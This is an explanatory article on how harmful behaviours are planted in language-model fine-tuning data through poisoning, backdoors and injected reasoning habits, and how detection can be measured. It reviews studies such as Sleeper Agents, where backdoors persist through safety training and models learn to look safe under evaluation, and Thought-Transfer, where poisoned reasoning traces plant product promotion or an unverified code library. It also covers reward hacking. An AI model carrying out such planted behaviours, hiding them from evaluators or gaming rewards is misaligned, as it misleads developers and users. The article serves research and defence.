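# Harmful behaviours planted in fine-tuning data, and how they can be detected

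## How fine-tuning data shapes a model, and where harm can enter

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A large language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then turns this model into a chat assistant, a programming tool or a system that answers medical questions, largely by training it on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Whoever supplies the examples therefore has some influence over how the finished model acts, and an attacker can use it to plant a behaviour that the developer never asked for and may never notice. Research on planted behaviours began with image classifiers in 2017 and has since moved to chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Researchers are also developing ways to detect these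 behaviours.

### What a model learns from examples and from scores

A fine-tuning example is usually a short written conversation. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a common layout: a system message with standing instructions, a user message with the question, and an assistant message with a reasoning trace (the written intermediate steps) followed by the final answer. The training procedure masks the first two messages, so the model learns to produce only the assistant's text. For example, the user might ask how many 12-seat minibuses 40 pupils need. The reasoning trace would contain the division of 40 by 12 and a check showing that three buses would leave four pupils behind, and the final answer would be "four". Training on this example teaches a little arithmetic, but also a habit of checking remainders, a tone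 and a typical length, and the procedure doesn't mark which of these is the intended lesson.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce such answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as minimising the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the example answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. This is zero when the model is certain to produce the example answer, and it grows as the probability falls. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) to make the example answer more likely. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or safe.

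Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the prompt alone. The model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, RL maximises the average of r(x, y), where r is the score and y is now the model's own answer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes an openly released model, reports 16 attempts for each prompt. That training uses GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If four of the 16 are right, training makes those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 fail, no attempt beats the average, so training has none to favour.

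This is the main reason why many pipelines run SFT first. A model fresh from general training may never produce a good answer, or may write it in a form that the scoring program cannot read. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, puts SFT ahead of seven other stages to establish stable answer formats and broad coverage before scoring begins. During RL, the recipe drops prompts that the model already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves. The answers used in SFT come from outside the model, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that they can introduce reasoning patterns that the model would not reliably produce by itself.

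The same property makes SFT data the obvious place to plant a harmful behaviour. RL can strengthen a behaviour only if it appears among the model's own attempts, whereas SFT can introduce a new one. Attackers can also target RL, though. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that training from human feedback may draw on large numbers of people, any of whom could submit poisoned judgements.

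SFT datasets are also far too large for anyone to read. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists about 5.27 million SFT examples, compared with pools of 8,500 to 35,500 prompts for its individual RL stages. Chang and colleagues used 9.01 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets, with the records as released. They removed 4,187 examples in a screen for leaked test questions, but searching for planted behaviour would need other tools.

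### Behaviour injection, poisoning and backdoors

Behaviour injection means adding examples of a chosen way of acting or reasoning to training data so that the model adopts it. The term doesn't imply malice. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, use the technique, under the name BRIDGE, to make later RL work better, and they warn in a single sentence that it could also install unsafe behaviour. In data poisoning, the hostile counterpart, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model acts as the attacker wants. The two can use the same mechanics, but they differ in who chose the behaviour and whether the developer knows about it.

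Some planted behaviours appear all the time. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse dangerous requests will comply whoever asks, so a routine safety test has a fair chance of exposing it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain condition, the trigger, is met. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor. A trigger can be a code word, but researchers have also used long passages, topics and even the language of the prompt, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments. The survey suggests thinking of a trigger as a pattern rather than a string of text.

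The distinction between the two is not always clear. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies attacks in which the model inserts the attacker's chosen content whenever it performs a certain type of task, and behaves normally otherwise. The behaviour needs no special phrase to trigger it, so it affects any user who requests that type of task. Testers will miss it if they only try other tasks.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model without an attacker. In experiments by Li and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning examples could weaken the safety behaviour of models that had already learned to follow instructions. They classify this as "safety alignment drift", a broad change in behaviour that needs no trigger. The survey also describes a deliberate attack that consists of harmless question-and-answer pairs, so intent is hard to infer from the data. For a defender, finding no suspicious text therefore proves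 little, and a damaged model is weak evidence of sabotage.

### From image classifiers to language models

Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its scenario, a user pays someone else to train an image classifier or downloads a ready-made one. Acting as the malicious trainer, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker was present. It misread between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs, depending on the sticker, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. The effect partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on marked ones. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues,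 2023) extended the attack to language models that learn to follow instructions, with an attacker who could only add examples to the training data. With 100 poisoned examples among roughly 5,000, a model judged 92.8% of negative texts to be positive if they mentioned a chosen name, on tasks that were absent from its training. Those poisoned examples were falsely labelled, which a human checker might spot, but the attack still reached 55.6% when all the labels were correct. In both studies, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high enough not to raise an alarm.

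*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, tested whether safety training would remove an existing backdoor. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. SFT on safe answers, RL and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so that they looked safe under evaluation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the study doesn't estimate how many released models carry a backdoor or show that models become deceptive on their own. Newer measurements vary widely.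 In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary SFT cut the attack success rate (the share of relevant test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears) from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on model size, and later RL did not consistently remove the remainder. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor from the earlier, general stage of training whose success rate barely changed, at 92.0% after SFT and 92.7% after RL, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts showed the behaviour. Another version in the same study had a success rate of only 13.1% after SFT.

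### Who could plant a behaviour

These studies assume very different attackers. Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access. Some can only add training data, some can edit the model's parameters directly, some distribute adapters (small add-on files that modify a model), and some can only upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service. Among people and organisations, four positions matter most.

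| Position | What it can change | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a public dataset | The examples in that dataset, including later versions | Its own data; rarely the rest of the mixture, the training settings or the defences |
| Supplier of a model or adapter | The parameters, and all the training behind them | Everything up to delivery; little of what the buyer does afterwards |
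| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The uploaded examples and a few settings | The tuned model's answers and sometimes the training error; not the parameters |
| Insider at the developer | Potentially data, code, settings and parameters | Potentially everything, including how the checks work |

The dataset publisher has the least control but perhaps the easiest way in. Wan and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, who could add 50 to 500 examples to a much larger pool and never saw the victim model's parameters. The attacker must guess what other data will be in the training mixture and whether the planted behaviour will survive training on it. Someone who contributes to a dataset that accepts outside submissions is in a similar position, but has fewer examples to work with.

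A supplier can do much more, since it can train a backdoor into a model, then test and adjust it before anyone else receives the model. But the supplier can't be sure the backdoor will survive when the buyer fine-tunes the model on data the supplier hasn't seen. Part of the backdoor in the *BadNets* classifier survived this kind of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning services are unusual because the customer who plants a harmful behaviour may also be the one who uses the model. In that case, the customer often aims to remove safeguards that the provider built in. The provider has an advantage that victims of a poisoned public dataset lack, because it holds the uploaded data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It may lose that advantage if the attacker is an insider. Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data, labels, source code and model parameters as separate capabilities, but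 an employee with broad permissions might have all of them and also be able to change what reviewers see.

### Where a check is possible, and how to measure one

A defender can look for a planted behaviour at three points, the first of which is the dataset, before training. Checking the data can stop the harm early and doesn't require a trained model, but there may be millions of examples to check, and some planted examples look harmless. Vassilev and colleagues observe that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it, so a careful attacker will keep that share small.

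The fine-tuning job as a whole provides more evidence. An auditor can read the data, then question the model before and after training and look for changes that the job's stated purpose does not explain. Providers of fine-tuning services are well placed to do this. Someone who downloads a finished model can often examine only the model itself, and what they can learn depends on their access. Li and colleagues distinguish between defenders who have all the parameters, only an adapter, the probabilities of output words, or only the final text. Methods that need less access are easier to deploy but usually weaker. They also found in experiments that a defence built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another, which is a reason to check at more than one point.

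Comparing such checks requires a few common measures. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful items a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a detector gives suspicion scores to eight training examples. The three harmful ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five harmless ones score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the user flags everything above 0.6, the detector catches two of the three harmful examples, a detection rate of 67%, and flags one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three harmful examples but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

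AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The eight examples form 15 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item, and the harmful item scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8.

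A detector with a good AUROC can still leave reviewers with a lot of work. Suppose a mixture of nine million examples, about the size that Chang and colleagues used, contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its AUROC could easily be 0.95. It would flag 900 poisoned examples and about 90,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 100 harmless examples for every poisoned one.

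## BRIDGE: injecting reasoning habits to make later training work better

Under the same RL, one model can improve steadily while another of similar size stalls or gets worse. Cen and colleagues argue that much depends on how the model already reasons when RL begins. Their method, BRIDGE, therefore adds reasoning habits to the worked solutions in the SFT data. It doesn't change the final answers or the RL algorithm.

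### Adding habits to a worked solution

BRIDGE needs problems in which some quantities depend on others. In an example from the paper, one school has 13 graphic design studios, 5 pottery classrooms and 6 painting rooms, which makes 24 classrooms. A second school has twice as many, and the answer is the difference between the two totals. These quantities form a directed acyclic graph, which has a point for each quantity, an arrow from each quantity to any that depend on it, and no loops. A valid solution calculates each quantity after the ones it depends on. A quantity is "locked" until all its inputs are known.

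The graph shows where each of three habits fits. Subgoal computation splits a calculation into single operations, so 13 + 5 + 6 becomes 18 + 6 and then 24. Information analysis gathers the relevant facts before a calculation, which here would mean restating that the answer is the difference between the two schools' totals. Reflection adds a short detour: an attempt to calculate a locked quantity, a remark that an input is missing, and a return to a quantity that is ready to calculate.

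Cen and colleagues put subgoal computation into every step and added the other two habits with a probability of 0.1. They ran SFT on the edited solutions, then RL with GRPO, using 32 attempts per problem. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting in the Llama runs. The score did not directly reward the habits. After SFT, they found that reflection made the models' answers more varied, which gives RL a wider range of attempts to learn from. The other two habits raised the probability that the models assigned to the reference solutions.

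### What one step of RL can teach

To explain why this might help, Cen and colleagues worked out how one RL step on a single training problem changes the model's expected score on other problems. In condensed notation, their result is:

ΔJ ≈ η · √(α(1 − α)) · E[A′ · (K₊ − K₋)]

ΔJ is the change in expected score, η is the learning rate (the size of the step), and α is the share of attempts at the training problem that were right. E[…] is an average over the model's answers to the other problems. A′ is positive for an answer that scored above its group's average and negative for one that scored below. K₊ is the answer's average "co-influence" with the right attempts at the training problem, and K₋ is its average with the wrong ones. In words, a step raises the expected score most when the model gets the training problem right about half the time, and when the things that separate right attempts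 from wrong ones also matter on other problems.

The factor √(α(1 − α)) takes this form because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the attempt's weight in training. If one attempt out of eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, each right attempt gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero.

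| Right answers out of 8 | α | √(α(1 − α)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

A single right answer already gives two-thirds of the maximum. Getting from none to one therefore matters more than getting from one to four.

Co-influence measures how far a change that makes one answer more likely also makes another more likely. An answer's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The co-influence of two answers is the inner product of their gradients, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy model with two parameters, the right answer to a new problem might have the gradient (1, 2), a right attempt at the training problem (2, 1), and a wrong attempt (1, −1). The new answer's co-influence with the right attempt, K₊,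 is then 2 + 2 = 4, and with the wrong attempt, K₋, it is 1 − 2 = −1. The difference is 5, so the training step helps with the new problem. If the right and wrong attempts had the same gradient, the difference would be zero and the step would not help with the new problem.

Real models have far too many parameters for this calculation, so Cen and colleagues computed gradients only for a small adapter and compressed them to 8,192 numbers. They sampled eight attempts at each of 2,000 problems. The BRIDGE models had the largest share of problems with both right and wrong attempts, and the largest estimated effect per step. A rival method, which added solutions with their steps reordered, also raised accuracy, but mainly by increasing the number of problems the model solved on all eight attempts. The model learns nothing from those problems under GRPO.

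Cen and colleagues tested whether mixed results alone were enough by skipping the habits and keeping only problems with one to seven right answers out of eight. This didn't improve on ordinary training, and adding the filter to BRIDGE made little difference. They conclude that co-influence matters more than mixed results. The experiment suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the filter controls the mixture only at the start of RL, and the model's accuracy changes during training. The formula has a similar limit, since it describes one small step and the experiments ran for 100 or 200.

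### Large gains after RL, sometimes from a worse start

The main tests used two sources of computer-generated problems. iGSM produced school-level maths questions whose difficulty depended on the number of operations. PromptBench produced arithmetic puzzles about abstract variables, with irrelevant facts mixed in. On PromptBench, the SFT examples were easier than the hardest RL problems, to imitate a developer with worked solutions only for easy tasks. The table shows accuracy on new problems about as hard as the hardest RL problems.

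| Benchmark and model | Ordinary data, before RL | Ordinary data, after RL | With injection, before RL | With injection, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, Qwen-1.5B | 40.2% | 46.2% | 44.8% | 91.4% |
| iGSM, Qwen-3B | 38.0% | 57.2% | 59.2% | 89.6% |
| iGSM, Llama-1B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 40.4% | 64.6% |
| PromptBench, Qwen-1.5B | 13.6% | 37.8% | 2.2% | 55.2% |
| PromptBench, Llama-1B | 12.6% | 27.8% | 6.0% | 47.6% |

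The gains extended to harder iGSM problems with 25 operations instead of 20, where Qwen-1.5B reached 83.0% with injection and 36.4% without. Extra data did not have the same effect. When one comparison method expanded the 2,000 SFT examples to 8,000 by shuffling the facts in each question, Qwen-1.5B reached only 60.4% on the 20-operation problems.

The PromptBench results are more surprising. A developer who chose between the two Qwen models by their scores after SFT would have rejected the one that finished 17 points ahead after RL. The formula helps explain how RL could work from such a poor start. If every attempt had an independent 2.2% chance of being right, about half the groups of 32 attempts would contain at least one right answer. This is only a rough guide, since some problems are much easier than others.

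When Cen and colleagues varied the probability of injecting information analysis and reflection on iGSM, every rate above zero beat zero, and the differences between those rates were small. It is less clear how many examples each rate affects. The paper's pseudocode seems to apply the probability to a whole example, so a rate of 0.1 would put each habit into about 200 of the 2,000 examples. But the text could also mean a separate draw at each step, in which case nearly four in five 15-step solutions would contain a given habit at least once at the same rate.

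Combining the habits mattered more for Llama-1B than for Qwen-1.5B. Each habit alone increased Qwen-1.5B's gains during RL, but single habits added little for Llama-1B, which did far better with the full set. All these models are small, and every problem has one answer that a program can check. Cen and colleagues list the narrow range of tasks as a limitation.

### The forerunner: habits matter even when the answers are wrong

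Two months before BRIDGE, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar view in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by comparing two models. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same RL on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

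Qwen's answers already showed more of four habits than Llama's did: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama the habits by SFT, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 1,000 examples in each priming dataset to show a chosen combination of habits. After priming with backtracking, alone or with other habits, Llama improved substantially during RL and could match or outperform Qwen. Priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler as long as the real examples, left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not cause the improvement.

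They also built a version of the dataset in which every solution showed the right habits but reached a wrong answer. Llama did as well after this priming as after priming on correct solutions. This makes sense because SFT supplied a way of searching for answers, and RL could then reward the searches that succeeded. RL checked every answer here, so the result doesn't mean that errors in training data are harmless in general.

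When Llama had all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became rarer. But when Gandhi and colleagues paired either subgoal setting or backward chaining with backtracking alone, the paired habit persisted. So whether a habit persisted through RL depended on which other habits were present, as well as on the task.

### Extending the two methods

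The surprising result about wrong answers has since held up in agents that answer questions by searching the web in several steps. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) studies four habits: checking information across sources, judging how reliable a source is, changing the search strategy, and recovering from mistakes. One version of Qwen3-1.7B learned these habits only from searches that ended in a wrong answer, and another only from searches that ended in a right one. Before RL, their average scores on three web benchmarks were 9.3 and 11.3. After RL, they were 23.5 and 23.6, compared with 13.9 for RL without any priming.

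Jin and colleagues also tried skipping the priming and rewarding the habits directly during RL, with a bonus of 0.1 for each one that appeared. The habits became much more common, with mistake recovery, for example, rising from 39.7% of searches to 86.5%. But on GAIA, one of the three benchmarks, the score was 7.8, against 16.3 for ordinary RL. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model earned the bonus by reproducing the outward signs of a habit without using it to solve the problem. A habit can therefore be common without being useful, which matters when a study measures only how often a behaviour appears.

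*Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds variety to SFT data instead of particular habits. A program converts a solution into formal symbols, rewrites it by rules that preserve correctness (for instance, a(b + c) becomes ab + ac), and turns the result back into prose. On school maths and logic problems, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this method gave the best accuracy after GRPO of those compared. Rewording the solutions without changing their steps was less effective. The finding is slightly at odds with BRIDGE, where adding solutions with reordered steps left Qwen-1.5B at 46.2% on iGSM, the same as with ordinary data. Reordering steps may be too shallow a kind of variety to help, but neither study tests that.

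*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead injects behaviour during RL itself. It covers open-ended tasks such as medical questions, where a second model scores each answer against a list of criteria. Ordinary GRPO can't teach a criterion that no attempt meets, so CriPO shows a copy of the model its best attempt and the unmet criteria, asks for a revision, and trains the original towards the word choices that the copy favours. With Qwen3-4B, the full method, which also corrects the scoring weights, beat GRPO by 3.3 points on average. RL pipelines that include such a step can introduce behaviour that was absent from the model's own attempts, so checking only the SFT data could miss it.

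### From useful habits to unsafe ones

Cen and colleagues warn that "unsafe behavior injection can lead to harmful consequences", but they ran no experiment to test this. Gandhi and colleagues and Jin and colleagues didn't test unsafe behaviour either, so we can only infer how far these findings apply to harmful habits.

The finding that a small number of examples is enough probably applies to harmful habits too, at least in part. A thousand priming examples changed how a three-billion-parameter model reasoned, and one person with access to a capable model could produce that many. However, those examples made up the entire SFT dataset. Among nine million others, they would be about 0.01% of the mixture, and none of the three studies tested such dilution. The injection-rate experiment in BRIDGE doesn't test it either, because subgoal computation remained in every example throughout. A harmful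 habit might also need more examples than a useful one if earlier safety training works against it.

Filtering for correct answers would probably offer little protection against harmful habits, because an example can contain one and still reach the right answer. BRIDGE attached its habits to correct solutions, and the experiments with wrong answers show that a model can pick up a habit whether or not the answer is right.

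A test before RL could mislead a safety team, just as it could have misled a developer on PromptBench. There is also evidence beyond BRIDGE that early scores are unreliable. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that, in one set of experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. A better predictor was whether the model solved a problem at least once in many attempts. These results concern ability, but the same reasoning suggests that a safety test before RL should sample many answers to each prompt and look for rare bad ones.

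Rare behaviours matter because RL can make them common. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular sentence. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made little progress for some 40 steps, but eventually learned to produce it reliably. A model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Learning was quick when SFT had raised the starting probability. A test with 20 prompts has roughly an even chance of missing a behaviour that appears in 3.5% of answers.

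But Clay and colleagues rewarded the sentence, and the analogy between useful and harmful habits is weakest here. BRIDGE works because its habits lead to right answers, which earn reward, while many harmful habits would earn none. Suppose a model has picked up a habit of recommending one company's products in its maths solutions, and four of its eight attempts at a problem are right. Each right attempt then has a weight of 1, and each wrong one a weight of −1. If the recommendation appears in two right attempts and two wrong ones, the weights cancel out, and the training step doesn't directly strengthen or weaken the habit. If it appears in one right attempt and three wrong ones, perhaps because it distracts from the calculation, the total is −2 and RL will tend to remove it. If it appears in three right attempts and one wrong one, the total is 2 and RL will tend to strengthen it.

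Some harmful habits do earn reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the score while bypassing or damaging the intended goal. A familiar example is a coding model that writes programs to pass the tests without solving the underlying problem. If someone injected such a habit through SFT, RL might strengthen it much as it strengthened backtracking in Countdown, and the developer would see the score rise.

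A habit that earns no reward won't necessarily disappear, either. GRPO often includes a small penalty for moving away from the pre-RL model, which would help preserve whatever SFT had taught, good or bad. *Agent-R²* (2026) reports that RL preserved the exploratory behaviour that SFT had introduced in agents, though that behaviour was useful. RL acts directly only on the answers the model produces during training, so if a backdoor's trigger never appears in the RL prompts, the planted behaviour is neither rewarded nor penalised. Training on other prompts could still change it, to the extent that the co-influence between the two kinds of answer is large. In *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), planting a backdoor in coding agents by SFT lowered their ordinary scores. A short period of RL recovered much or all of the loss, but the attack success rate barely moved, from 94.8%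 to 96.2% in one model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in another.

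## Reasoning datasets that raise test scores and carry a hidden bias

The BRIDGE experiments covered only useful habits. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning datasets that raised their maths and science scores but also planted an unwanted behaviour, such as recommending a textbook that doesn't exist. Nearly all of the improvement, though, seems to have come from the harmless part of the data.

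### A poisoned version of a useful dataset

Many developers teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on public collections of worked solutions. Chaudhari and colleagues list several from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. OpenThoughts-114k has about 76,000 downloads a month and OpenR1-Math-220k about 14,000. The dataset they used most, s1K, has about 2,000. It contains only 1,000 examples, but a single reasoning trace can run to thousands of words, so reading them all takes a long time.

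In this scenario, the attacker alters the reasoning traces in about 1% of a dataset's examples and publishes the altered dataset. The questions and final answers stay the same, so checking for wrong answers doesn't reveal the changes. The attacker doesn't know which model the victim will train or with what settings, and has no access to the model afterwards.

The attacker tries to maximise the average of f(answer) over each of two sets of questions, where f is 1 if the answer meets some condition and 0 if it doesn't. For the target task, the condition is that the planted behaviour appears, so the average is the attack success rate. For standard benchmarks, the condition is that the answer is right. In earlier poisoning attacks, the attacker aimed only to keep benchmark scores from falling. Here the attacker wants them to rise, so that developers have a reason to use the data.

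The training set contains no questions of the target type, but the planted material is in its reasoning traces, so the model only has to carry the behaviour over from, say, chemistry problems to questions about online privacy.

### Names transferred more easily than false beliefs

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. Most used ten poisoned examples out of 1,000, and the programming experiment used 200 out of 20,000. The attack success rates come from 100 test questions on each target task.

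| Planted behaviour | Subject of the poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a fictional chemistry textbook | Organic chemistry | 79% |
| Claiming that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | Organic chemistry | 43% |
| Recommending one company's VPN (a service that encrypts internet traffic) | Organic chemistry | 69% |
| Overstating how anonymous a VPN makes its users | Organic chemistry | 22% |
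| Using an unverified software library in web-scraping code | Mixed programming tasks | 98% |

Before training, the model showed none of the four chemistry and privacy behaviours on the test questions. The two chemistry behaviours also never appeared in answers about other subjects. The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 70%, but the rates varied widely, and only two of the five behaviours reached that level.

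Adding a name to an answer was much easier than changing what the model said about a concept. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a false concept competes with correct information from the model's earlier training. Still, the lowest figure is above the 5% to 15% they cite for earlier research that kept the answers correct and used a question's topic as the trigger.

A forum post, *reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization*, argues that poisoned traces could be especially dangerous because they might teach a model how to think about a goal, not just what to do in particular situations. An attacker might then need fewer examples to plant a complex behaviour such as secret loyalty to someone. The results in the table only modestly support this idea. Ten examples were enough for a product recommendation to transfer from chemistry to online privacy, but the behaviour that depended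 on changing the model's beliefs transferred least.

The behaviours are also fairly mild, except for the software library. If an attacker published malicious code under that library's name, programmers who ran the model's code could install it without noticing. None of the experiments tested whether poisoned traces could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Model size, poisoning rate and later training

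Chaudhari and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the poisoned dataset and found that larger models learned both the useful reasoning and the planted behaviour better. Benchmark scores fell for the two smallest models and rose for the two largest, while attack success rose with size. A developer with a small model would therefore have little reason to keep the dataset.

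Attack success also rose with the share of poisoned examples, from zero with clean data to over 80% when 2% were poisoned. Fine-tuning used only the attacker's dataset, so these rates may not hold when that dataset is part of a larger mixture.

Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably reduce the planted behaviours. The rate of product recommendations stayed near 80% regardless of the reasoning limit. The false chemistry claim became less common as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), but returned at limits of 4,096 and above.

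Further fine-tuning on an equally large set of clean examples barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 81% to 80%. When the further training combined new clean data with the original poisoned set, the rate was 83%. The clean examples may have provided little training signal to change the model's answers on the target task. The team also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, using 10,000 pairs of maths solutions. In the three-billion-parameter model, two rounds of DPO reduced attack success from 60% to 51%, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 63.8% to 51.2%.

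Clean data may work better if the model trains on it alongside the poisoned data from the start. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken a different poisoning attack. However, the defender needs enough trusted data, which is difficult for someone who turned to public datasets because they had little data of their own.

### Where the higher scores came from

Chaudhari and colleagues report gains of 10 to 15 percentage points on the benchmarks MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME24 (the 2024 problems from a US maths competition). In the VPN recommendation experiment, for example, MATH-500 rose from 78.0% to 88.2%, GPQA from 39.4% to 51.0%, and AIME24 from 20.0% to 33.3%. One result falls below the reported range, a 6.1-point gain on GPQA in the experiment with the false claim about VPN anonymity.

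All these gains are relative to the original model, before any training on reasoning traces, so they reflect the combined effect of all 1,000 examples, 990 of which were clean. Measuring what the ten poisoned examples contributed would require training the same model on the same dataset without the planted part and comparing the two models.

The experiment that varied the poisoning rate comes closest to this comparison. Benchmark scores stayed about level as the share of poisoned examples rose, and Chaudhari and colleagues describe the poison's effect on these scores as marginal. If the poisoned examples had caused the gain, more of them should have produced a larger one.

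Other researchers have found similar gains with clean data. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on s1K-1.1, an updated version of s1K. The fine-tuned model scored 80.8% on MATH-500, up from 77.1% for the original model, and 19.0% on AIME24, up from 12.3%. Chan, Nanni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the same clean data. On AIME24, models with 14 billion or more parameters clearly improved, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse. The poisoned data produced much the same pattern, which suggests that the dataset causes it, not the attack.

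None of these studies exactly matches the 14-billion-parameter gains, and some of the numbers are too noisy for a close comparison. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 20.0% to 33.3% means ten right answers instead of six. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, which affects the words a model chooses, produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their tests, with small benchmarks the worst affected. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave AIME24 scores between 56.7% and 80.0%, and GPQA scores between 55.6% and 65.2%. The smaller GPQA gain for the false VPN claim could therefore be due to chance. The ten-point rise on MATH-500 is harder to attribute to chance, since it amounts to 51 more correct answers out of 500.

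*Phantom Transfer* shows how useful it is to compare a poisoned model with one trained on clean data. GPT-4.1's average answer to a set of test prompts shrank from 273 characters to 33 after training on the poisoned data, and to 32 after training on clean data, so the shortening can't be attributed to the poison.

*Thought-Transfer* seems to have had no direct replication or published reply by December 2026. Another group could settle the matter by repeating both the clean and the poisoned training several times, which would take little compute by the field's standards. Chaudhari and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model in about three hours and 20 minutes on four graphics processors.

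### Would developers adopt the poisoned data?

Chaudhari and colleagues argue that the higher scores create "a dangerous incentive" to adopt poisoned datasets. That incentive comes from the useful data the attacker started with, not from the poisoning. A developer who compared s1K with a poisoned copy would expect about the same scores from both, and would have no reason to prefer the copy.

High test scores are a stronger reason to choose a poisoned dataset when no clean version is available. An attacker could publish a new poisoned dataset that is better than its rivals, and developers who choose datasets by benchmark scores would tend to choose it. This takes the attacker more work, because someone has to produce the good data. The experiments don't show how often developers choose datasets this way.

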